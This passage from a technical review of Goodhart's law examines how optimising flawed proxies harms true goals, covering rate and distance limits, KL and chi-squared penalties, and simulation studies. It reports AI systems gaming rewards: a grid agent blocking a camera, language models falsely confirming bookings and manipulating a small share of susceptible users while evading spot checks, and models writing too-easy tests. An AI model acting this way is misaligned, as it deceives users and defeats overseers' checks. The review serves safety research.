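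They call the ratio of an attribute's marginal utility to its marginal use of resources its *sensitivity*. In the load model, if one treats the machine's condition as the omitted attribute, its sensitivity is always 1 and the sensitivity of output is 10/u. At the starting load, output has a sensitivity of 2.5, so giving up some condition for more output is worthwhile. The two sensitivities are equal at u = 10, where V peaks.

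Without further assumptions, regular checks by a person can hardly be relied on to prevent the decline. A machine might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only plan certain not to lose utility is to switch the machine off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as the proxy gain requires. They also assume that the person puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy and revises it at fixed intervals. Under those assumptions, any proxy gain within some neighbourhood of the current state also raises utility. If the machine moves slowly enough to stay inside that neighbourhood until the next check, utility is guaranteed to improve.

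The theorem's guarantee depends on both a rate limit and a human checkpoint. In the load model, adding x to a load of u raises V only if x is less than 20 − 2u. Suppose someone who knows the wear curve checks every eight days and approves the next eight only if V will be higher at the end of them. If the load rises by 1 a day, the controller goes from 4 to 12 and stops there, with V at 4.8. If it rises by 0.1 a day, the controller stops at 9.6, with V at 4.99, but takes 56 days to get there. Over those 56 days, the faster controller delivers a total V of about 267 and the slower one about 244. A tighter rate limit ends closer to the optimum but can deliver less total V for a long time.

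Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that must hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. With a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. They add that keeping a large and partly unknown set of attributes constant is itself a hard problem. In the load model, this rule would keep the controller at u = 4, because output can't rise without extra wear.

### Why the proxy first helps and then harms

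In the load model V turns down because wear grows faster than output. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same turn can occur when neither the goal nor the proxy has any such curvature. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each entry in this list by its reward and adding the results gives the total reward. Every reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and the occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid in that space. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy's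 occupancy measure through the solid in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along that side.

An example with two quantities, x and y, neither of which can exceed 1, shows the consequence. Let the proxy be x + 2y and the goal 3y − x. The angle between the directions in which they increase fastest is 45 degrees, so they agree fairly well. Starting from (0, 0), the steepest path up the proxy leads to (0.5, 1), where both proxy and goal have risen to 2.5. Because y has now reached its limit, the process has to change direction. It can still improve the proxy by raising x alone, which lowers the goal, so it moves to (1, 1), where the proxy is 3 and the goal has fallen to 2.

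Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a rule for stopping in time. A step that makes an angle φ with the proxy direction R₁ raises the proxy by |R₁|cos φ per unit of distance. If the true goal may lie up to θ away from the proxy, some possible goal gets worse as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < |R₁| sin θ.

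In the example |R₁| is √5, and with θ = 45° the threshold is about 1.58. On the first stretch the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so the process continues. Along the wall it gains only 1, so the rule stops the process at the corner, where the goal is highest. If the designer wrongly believes that the proxy is within 20 degrees of the goal, the threshold falls to 0.76, the process continues past the corner, and the goal drops to 2. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if θ is too small, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

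Setting θ too high can also sacrifice reward. If the goal were really x + 3y, only about 8 degrees from the proxy, it would reach 4 at (1, 1), but the 45-degree rule would stop at 3.5. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial tasks such as grid mazes, trees and randomly generated environments. It prevented the drop in the goal every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Without the rule, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is not a valid estimate for cooling systems or feeds.

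They also report that short-sighted agents suffered less from the problem. But in their main set-up the proxy and the goal discount the future equally, so this is not evidence that a short-term metric can safely stand in for a long-term goal.

### Errors with heavy tails

A metric may also err less systematically, scoring some options too high and others too low. Let M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G the goal and ξ the error. One can represent optimisation as keeping only the fraction α of many candidate settings with the highest M. A smaller α means stronger optimisation.

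*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The paper first assumes that the error is independent of the goal. If both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, a high-scoring candidate's expected goal is half its score, so a candidate that scores 10 has an expected goal of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected goal of 10. Stronger selection keeps helping, although the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates slowly fades.

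If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the expected goal rises with the score and then levels off. Once the score exceeds what the goal could account for, any further increase reflects only more error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

If the error has a power-law tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligibly so, the expected goal value rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. A very high score almost always comes from one huge error, and huge errors are about as common among poor candidates as among good ones. In the limit, the expected goal value returns to the average of all candidates, the same as with no selection. "Harmful" in this theorem means losing the earlier gains. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is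 heavier, and selection remains safe when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the bounded case. If the metric and goal have correlation ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(ρ⁻² − 1) of candidates can be counter-productive. For a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is nearly half. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply generally, since when they gave the goal a power-law tail as well, the harm began only at far stronger selection.

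Error may not be independent of the goal, and dropping that doubtful assumption can make the results better or worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Strong selection on the metric then favors cases from the thick tails, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Routine checks of the metric's bias and variance would not reveal this problem.

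Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, treat dependence between goal and error more generally. When the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the expected goal still rises without limit, whatever their correlation, a case they call benign. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which large errors go with low values of the goal. For scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 100, that is 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.00000001 for b = 5, compared with an average of 1 without selection. The expected goal falls faster with the lighter tail in this example, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine how much harm selection does.

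In a toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error comes from feedback. An algorithm recommends items to a user whose stated taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen, and the test used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. The 100,000 candidates differ only in their adaptation rate, which is how far they adjust after each reply. Test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the candidate with the best test score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. The test chose a rate of 0.19 when the best rate was 0.31, so the chosen algorithm adapted too slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly call the example suggestive and not compelling, but it shows that slow adaptation is not necessarily safe.

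### KL penalties and trust regions

For a learned policy, "distance" needs a definition, because a policy has no single dial like the load u. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy P and a reference Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where x runs over the possible actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as P favours actions that are rare under Q.

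Designers use it in two ways that are easy to confuse. A *trust region* caps the divergence between each new policy and the policy that collected the latest data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that this keeps the estimates of each action's value reliable, since data from one policy reveal little about a very different one. The reference policy changes with every update, so a trust region is a rate limit.

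In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, the reference stays put. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to maximise

E[U] − β·D(π‖π₀),

where U is the score from the reward model, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model before this training and β sets the strength of the pull. This *KL penalty* is a soft distance limit. It resembles the leakage term in adaptive control.

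The penalty is meant to contain errors in the reward model, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely if those errors have heavy tails. For any average reward, however high, and any divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy reaches that reward without exceeding that divergence. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. If a new policy produces rewards above a million 10 times in a million, the average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is only about 0.0003. If it instead produces rewards above a billion 10 times in a billion, the average rises by just as much, and the divergence is below 0.000001. Either policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, so if the extreme rewards are errors, the change brings the goal no closer. If the chance of a reward above t fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the same kind of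 change would require a divergence of about 10 at any high threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that have light tails and are independent of the goal. As the penalty loosens, the best policy's utility rises without limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. A search for extreme cases also found little. Using the best text it found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the reward by about 0.03 and produced a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

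Independence is again the weak assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the utility of an answer follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers with a utility between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Although this error is light-tailed and zero on average, the highest scores come almost entirely from these middling answers, so the expected utility can't rise above 1 under strong selection. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and utility explains why trained models get worse under heavy optimisation even where the reward model's tails look light.

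Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward where it fits the task. It doesn't fit every task. For example, a trading program has no incentive to avoid very large losses if its reward ignores their size.

### How small steps add up

A trust region limits each update but does not directly limit their sum. *Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the policies. An update with a divergence of 0.001 therefore changes the probability of any event by at most √0.0005, or about 0.022.

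Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so after n updates the policy is at most 0.022n away from where it started. After 45 updates this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance between two policies, so it no longer rules out any policy. If the controller updates daily, the guarantee lasts about six weeks.

A policy may have barely drifted even when the summed bound is empty. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a divergence of 0.001 allows each probability to shift by about 0.022. If every update pushes the same way, the policy chooses one action almost always after about 35 updates. If the updates go up or down at random, the typical shift after 45 of them is about 0.15. If they alternate, the policy is never more than 0.022 from its starting point, even after a thousand updates. For a given number of updates, the summed bound is the same in all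 three cases, and only a direct comparison of the current policy with the original can distinguish them.

That comparison has to use the two policies directly, because summing the divergences of the separate steps gives a misleading total. For small changes in a constant direction, the divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of steps. Ten steps with a divergence of 0.001 each lead to a total divergence of about 0.1, while their sum is 0.01.

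A distance limit avoids this problem. If π₀ is the approved version and stays fixed, keeping D(πₙ‖π₀) below 0.001 keeps the policy within 0.022 of π₀ after any number of updates. The guarantee ends when someone approves the current version as the new reference.

### Limits on states instead of actions

Small changes can also add up between updates, while the policy is fixed. Suppose that every hour a controller in the office building moves the target temperature up or down by 0.1 °C. The approved policy chooses up and down with equal probability. A new version chooses up 55 per cent of the time, a divergence of just 0.005 per decision. Over two weeks, or 336 decisions, it raises the target by about 3.4 °C on average. A limit on each action would have allowed this, although the building ends up in a condition it would rarely have reached under the approved policy. The same limit could block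 a harmless change, such as switching from one pump to an identical one, which changes the policy's actions completely but does not affect the state of the building.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), therefore limit the change in the occupancy measure, so that the limit covers the states a policy visits. Harm to the goal usually depends on where the system ends up, and a tiny change in actions can lead somewhere new. They also measure the change differently. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result about heavy tails applies to KL divergence on states as well as on actions. *Correlated Proxies* favours the chi-squared divergence,

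χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x),

which penalises moves towards rare events much more severely. In the example with rewards above a million, the KL divergence was about 0.0003. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

*Correlated Proxies* establishes that optimising a proxy under this kind of limit leads to a provable improvement in the unknown true reward. The idea behind such a guarantee takes only a few lines. Measure the proxy and the goal over the states that the reference policy visits, and scale both to mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation there is r, then

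proxy = r·goal + √(1 − r²)·error,

where the error is uncorrelated with the goal and also has variance 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of the error by at most √χ². It follows that

gain in goal ≥ [gain in proxy − √(1 − r²)·√χ²] / r.

With r = 0.8 and χ² held at 0.25, the term to subtract is 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.45 then guarantees a gain of at least 0.19 in the goal, but a proxy gain of 0.2 does not guarantee that the goal improves at all.

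This result is stronger than a plain distance limit because it links the permitted change to the quality of the metric. To apply it, the designer must estimate r, which requires measuring the goal, at least over the states that the reference policy visits. Entering a state that the reference policy never visits makes χ² infinite, so any finite limit excludes all such states, good or bad.

A large system has too many states to list, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan train a second network to distinguish between the two policies' states and estimate the divergence from its outputs. This makes the limit approximate. In every environment they tested, limiting the occupancy measure gave a higher true reward than limiting the actions. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty in their tests.

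### Testing a policy before it takes over

Limits on distance restrict how far a new policy can move from the old one, regardless of how well it performs. *High-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, allows the new policy to take over only if existing data show, at a chosen confidence level, that it performs at least as well as the old one.

The data come from the old policy, so they need reweighting. For each logged sequence of decisions, one multiplies the recorded return by the probability of that sequence under the new policy and divides by its probability under the old one. The average of these weighted returns estimates how the new policy would have done. A statistical inequality then turns the estimate into a lower bound. With the simplest one, due to Hoeffding, and n sequences whose weighted returns lie between 0 and b, the bound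 is

estimate − b·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted risk of error.

Suppose the old policy earns 0.50 on average, the new one has an estimate of 0.60, b is 5 and δ is 5 per cent. With 1,000 sequences the lower bound is 0.41, so the old policy stays. With 4,000 it is 0.503, and the new policy may replace it. Large changes take more data to certify because they can produce large weights, and the data required grow with the square of the largest weight. If the new policy makes each recorded choice only 10 per cent more likely, a sequence of 50 choices has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. In effect, the method limits how far the new policy can differ from the old one, and the limit loosens as more data are collected.

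Its guarantee applies to whatever return the designer has recorded. A controller for the load model that logs output would pass every test on the way from 4 to 20, because output rises with each step. If it logged V instead, any increase beyond u = 10 would fail. The guarantee also assumes that the environment still behaves as it did when the data were collected, which is questionable when users adapt to the system.

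### What a limit cannot supply

Each guarantee about the goal in these models relies on some prior knowledge of the goal, whether a list of sensitivities, an angle, the tail of an error or a correlation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody has this knowledge for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down as a function. The distribution of the error is therefore also unknown, and nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will turn harmful. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

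The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion is harder to apply than it looks, because a safety margin is a distance from the breaking point, and if nobody knows where that point is, the size of the margin is a guess. Maier and colleagues also treat the harmful regime as a plausible default. This is a judgement, since the theorems they cite cover particular families of distributions, and they say the relevant distributions are unknown.

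The load model illustrates the difficulty if we add a second machine whose wear is u²/80 instead of u²/20. Its V peaks at u = 40 with a value of 20. While both controllers raise the load by the same amount each day, their logs of the metric are identical, so no rule based only on those logs can stop the first machine at 10 and let the second continue to 40. A distance limit of 3 keeps both at a load of 7, which leaves V below its peak by 0.45 a day on the first machine and by more than 13 a day on the second. An inspector who measured wear at the starting load would find 0.8 a day on the first machine and 0.2 on the second. If the inspector also knew that wear grows with the square of the load, that single measurement on each machine would be enough to calculate its peak before either controller had changed the load.

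## Simulation experiments with controllers trained on flawed metrics

In a simulation, researchers can see both the proxy and the goal, just as a reader of the load model can see V while the machine's owner sees only output. They define both, train a controller on the proxy, and record what happens to each. They can also change a single feature, such as the size of the controller's neural network, and run everything again, which makes simulations good evidence about causes. But simulations are poor evidence about how often problems occur in practice, because researchers often pick proxies that they expect to cause trouble, and a simulated driver or patient reacts only in the ways that somebody has programmed.

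### Traffic, epidemics and blood glucose

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with flawed rewards to test whether more capable agents do more damage. In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the learned policy drives some of them. The goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Policies with small networks let the joining car merge, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that it could not slow the motorway traffic.

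A hypothetical example shows how this raises the proxy score. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more wants to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stands still, the average is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6. The second arrangement scores higher, although the stationary car never reaches its destination.

In the epidemic task, a policy set the level of public restrictions, and one proxy left out their political downsides. In the glucose task, a policy dosed insulin for simulated patients. The proxy was the medical risk from high or low blood sugar, while the goal was to minimize the patient's total expected cost, including insulin. More capable policies lowered the risk in ways that made treatment more expensive. A health service might well prefer that proxy to the goal. "True reward" in such experiments means only the reward that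 the researchers designated as true.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the fineness of the available actions, the noise in the observations and the length of training. With five of the nine flawed proxies they tried, more capable agents scored higher on the proxy and lower on the goal. The goal score declined gradually in glucose control and dropped abruptly at some level of capability in the other four cases.

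The abrupt drops make extrapolation risky. A developer who had tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen proxy and goal improve together, with no reason to expect the blocked slip road. The drops are weaker evidence about rate limits, because many of the comparisons are between separately trained policies of different sizes, whereas a rate limit restricts changes between successive versions of one controller.

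Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. These detectors worked well in some tasks but did little better than guessing in others.

*Correlated Proxies* again used traffic, epidemic and glucose control, and added a language model and a small grid world. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan wanted a definition of reward hacking that could be checked. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some *base policy* produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the traffic task, the base policy imitates ordinary human driving, where higher speeds do go with shorter journeys.

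Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition of reward hacking requires more than proxy divergence. Between loads of 10 and 16 in the load model, V is falling but remains above its starting value, so this would not count as reward hacking under their definition.

In every environment Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested, unrestrained optimisation met their definition of reward hacking. Proxy and true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down during training and the true reward ended below the base policy's. When they penalised changes in the states the policies reached, the policies beat the base policy on the true reward. When they penalised actions instead, they found it difficult in some environments to choose a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking but weak enough to allow worthwhile improvement.

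The strength of the penalty is harder to choose outside a simulation. A researcher who knows the true reward can try several strengths and see which one works, but a developer has to choose without that knowledge. Chi-squared penalties are less sensitive to this choice than KL penalties, which may therefore matter more in practice than their higher scores.

### Proxy and goal as a language model moves away from its start

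Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the score on the true goal changes with distance from the starting policy. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step of training, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

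They did this in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold score set to zero at the start, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

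where α and β depend on the reward model.

The first curve has the same form as the load model. If d is the distance from the starting load of 4, the change in V is exactly d(0.6 − 0.05d), which peaks at d = 6 and returns to zero at d = 12. On any curve of this form, the gains vanish at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve, they vanish at e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence. In both cases the proxy score doesn't reveal the turning point, because it keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall.

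Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores that declined later or more gently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size hardly learned anything. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they performed better to begin with, but they did not overoptimise noticeably more.

Gao and colleagues' findings on the KL penalty bear most directly on distance limits. This penalty softly pulls the model back toward its starting point. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might be particularly sensitive to their training set-up.

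A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful as a distance limit, because it fixes where on the curve the process ends, but it does not raise the peak.

Two later works bear on these results. *Correlated Proxies* found the same breakdown in its own language model experiment, which supports the basic pattern. Its case for limiting a different divergence revises the remedy, since Gao and colleagues had tested only the KL penalty. A theoretical work, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), offers a simple account of why the curve turns. It splits the reward into two parts,

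r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the raters happened to reward, and α (a different quantity from the one in the curves above) measures how well the reward is aligned. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the total to 1. Lowering λ loosens the limit.

This example uses α = 0.5 and three kinds of answer. Good answers have q = 0.8, poor ones have q = 0.4, and neither has the spurious feature (s = 0). Flattering answers have q = 0.2 and s = 1. The rewards for good, poor and flattering answers are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. Before training, the model gives good and poor answers 49.5 per cent of the time each and flattering ones 1 per cent of the time, so the average acceptability is about 0.60. Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 over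 these answers, and the reward model would pass a routine check.

| Penalty strength λ | Flattering answers | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.48 |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% | 0.20 |

At first the training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Once few poor answers remain, further training mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences* gives its own example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

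The gold model in all these experiments is a reward model trained on human judgements, so any bias it shares with the proxies, such as one toward long answers, does not show up as an error. The experiments can therefore understate how far a proxy diverges from what people want.

### Learners that change their own users

The traffic and language model experiments keep the goal fixed and let the policy change. When the controlled system is a population of users, the policy can also change that population.

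*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a learner with a short horizon can be given a reason, from outside the learner, to make its users easier to predict later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has no such reason of its own.

Their simplest test resembles a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own future. At each step, the agent can take a small gain or forgo it to improve the reward at the next step. In an example with made-up payoffs, a selfish action earns 1 now, while a cooperative action earns nothing now but adds 2 to the next reward. An agent with a horizon of one step should always be selfish and earn 1 per step, even though always cooperating would earn it 2 per step.

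Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. Several copies of the learner run in parallel, and the system periodically replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Each copy's own learning rule still counts only the immediate reward, but the outer loop compares total rewards over many steps, so it favours any copy that happens to cooperate. In the tests, agents trained this way sometimes learned to cooperate.

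The mechanism that led to cooperation also operated in a simulated recommender, where the items shown affected which users came back and what interested them. With the outer loop, the learners made better predictions partly by shifting the users. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. Another learner then gets the benefit of any shift in the users, so the outer loop can no longer reward the learner that caused it. With context swapping, the learners passed the simple tests.

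The recommender was a toy model with invented user behaviour, but its structure is common. A company that retrains its ranker each day on clicks and chooses between versions each quarter based on growth has an inner learner that optimises for the short term and an outer loop that optimises for the long term.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied another way of exploiting a population, treating its members differently. They trained language models, chiefly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on approval from simulated users. OpenAI had added this kind of signal to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. The tasks included talking to someone in distress, booking travel and answering political questions. Another language model played the users and rated the conversations.

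The trained models learned to get good ratings by harmful means. When its system failed, a booking assistant could tell the user that the booking had gone through, because the user gave the rating before finding out. In the therapy-like conversations, models encouraged harmful habits in users who would reward them for it.

Most users would not be susceptible to manipulation, so in one set of experiments Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users susceptible. The models learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. Distance limits and spot checks can both miss this. If a model changes its behaviour completely for 2 per cent of users and not at all for the rest, no event's overall probability changes by more than 0.02. A limit of 0.001 on the KL divergence would allow a change of up to 0.022,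 so a limit on total variation set at 0.022 would let the model's change through. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the process and used a second model to filter out manipulative conversations before training on the rest. Both measures helped in some tasks but backfired in others, where the manipulation that remained was subtler. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language largely failed to detect the problem.

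Real users might respond differently from the simulated ones, which approved of manipulation because their instructions made them susceptible. A real person who discovers that the hotel has no booking may never trust the assistant again. The 2 per cent figure was chosen for the experiment and is not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The experiments do show that a model can learn to treat users differently without being told to, if their feedback differs.

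### When a short horizon protects

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon, so far part of the problem, as part of the remedy. The method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is designed to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which early actions prepare for an exploit that earns reward later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent at step t learns to maximise

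rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ discounts the future. MONA credits the action only with its immediate reward plus a score for approval,

rₜ + A(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the situation and aₜ is the action. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, sets A by judging how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer thus looks ahead on the agent's behalf, and whatever later happens as a result of the action never feeds back into how the agent learned to choose it.

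Suppose that preparing an exploit reduces the reward at the first step by 0.1 and raises the reward at the second from 1 to 5. An ordinary agent with γ = 1 learns to prepare the exploit because its total reward is then 4.9 instead of 1. An agent that gets credit only for the first step has no incentive to prepare it, since preparation only loses 0.1. But it also has no incentive for honest preparation that reduces the first reward by the same amount. Adding an approval score of 0.5 for preparations that the overseer understands and expects to help makes honest preparation worthwhile, without rewarding preparation for the exploit as long as the overseer sees no merit in it.

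Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning its reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were too easy, which made the program simple to write but bad. In the second, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them, and could raise its score by encoding the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the third, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ended once a camera detected a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and then push in more boxes. MONA prevented the multi-step exploit in all three settings.

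The MONA paper acknowledges that its experiments are small and that the method has limits. MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits into a single step. It also depends on the overseer's foresight, because an agent that gets no credit for later results cannot discover a good long-term plan that the overseer fails to recognise. It may therefore perform worse than an ordinary agent.

MONA is consistent with the cases in which a short horizon does harm, because the harms arise in different ways. In the office building, saving energy this hour can cause mould next month without the controller planning it. The mould is a side effect that falls outside the metric, and a short horizon makes such side effects more likely to go uncounted. In the grid world, the agent has to give up time now to block the camera. It can learn to do that only from a later reward, so an agent trained with a short horizon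 doesn't learn it.

A longer horizon helps if the harm eventually shows up in the metric, as when annoyed users leave and their clicks stop. It does not by itself fix a metric that omits the harm. A cooling controller that minimised energy use over a whole year would still ignore humidity, and it would have more time to find ways of saving energy that harm the tenants.

The work of Krueger and colleagues implies that MONA keeps an agent short-sighted only if every loop around the agent is short-sighted too. If a developer trains ten agents with MONA and keeps the one with the best long-term results, the selection favors any agent that happened to learn a multi-step exploit. One round of selection among ten agents is weak pressure, but repeated rounds would come close to population-based training.

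### Adaptation speed as a safety condition

Three works from 2026 test restraints on systems whose environment keeps changing. Unlike the experiments above, they take the safety measure as given and examine whether the system can keep up with those changes.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the usual worry about fast adaptation round. A controller may be unsafe because it adapts more slowly than the world changes. The method forecasts how far conditions will shift over the next ten updates, A, and compares this with the size of shift, C, from which the learner has recovered safely in the past. If the ratio ρ = A/C exceeds 1, the controller becomes more cautious. The highest risk it will accept from an action falls to

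τ₀ − λ(ρ − 1),

where τ₀ is the normal threshold and λ sets how sharply the caution grows. With τ₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2, a forecast shift of 3 and a capacity of 2, the threshold drops to 0.4. A *shield* replaces any action above the threshold with the least risky one available.

Tomashevskiy trained four variants of the learner in a driving simulator in which a car merges into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness switch at random. Each variant trained for 20,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The first had no safety mechanism, the second lowered the learner's reward for risky actions when ρ exceeded 1, the third used the shield, and the fourth did both. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, the learner with no safety mechanism was in an unsafe state 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent with the adjusted reward, 5.1 per cent with the shield and 4.4 per cent with both. From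 3,000 to 5,000 steps after the switch, the shield alone did best at 3.1 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent with both and 7.0 per cent with no safety mechanism.

These figures support the claim that the protected variants were safer, but hardly anything more specific. Conditions switched with a probability of one half at every step, so each window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 further switches, and the measure cannot isolate recovery from any single switch. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows overlap with later switches. No variant used a shield with a fixed threshold, so it is unclear whether the forecast of adaptation speed helped or whether any shield would have done as well.

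The reported unsafe rates are also inconsistent with the study's definitions. For the shield alone, the study reports a worst rate of 3.4 per cent over any 1,000 steps, but an average of 5.1 per cent over the 1,000 steps after a switch. By definition, the first figure cannot be lower than the second. The results for the adjusted reward have the same problem, so at least one of the measures must have been computed differently. Tomashevskiy adds that the evaluation does not include a full analysis of task performance, which matters because a car can stay very safe by never merging.

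An earlier method by the same author limits the controller's actions but not its learning. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) starts with a total safety budget for a whole journey and divides what remains by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may use at most 0.1. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 2/50, or 0.04, and dense or quickly changing traffic lowers it further. Every action stays within its limit, provided that the method correctly estimates how much of the budget each action will use and that a safe enough alternative always exists.

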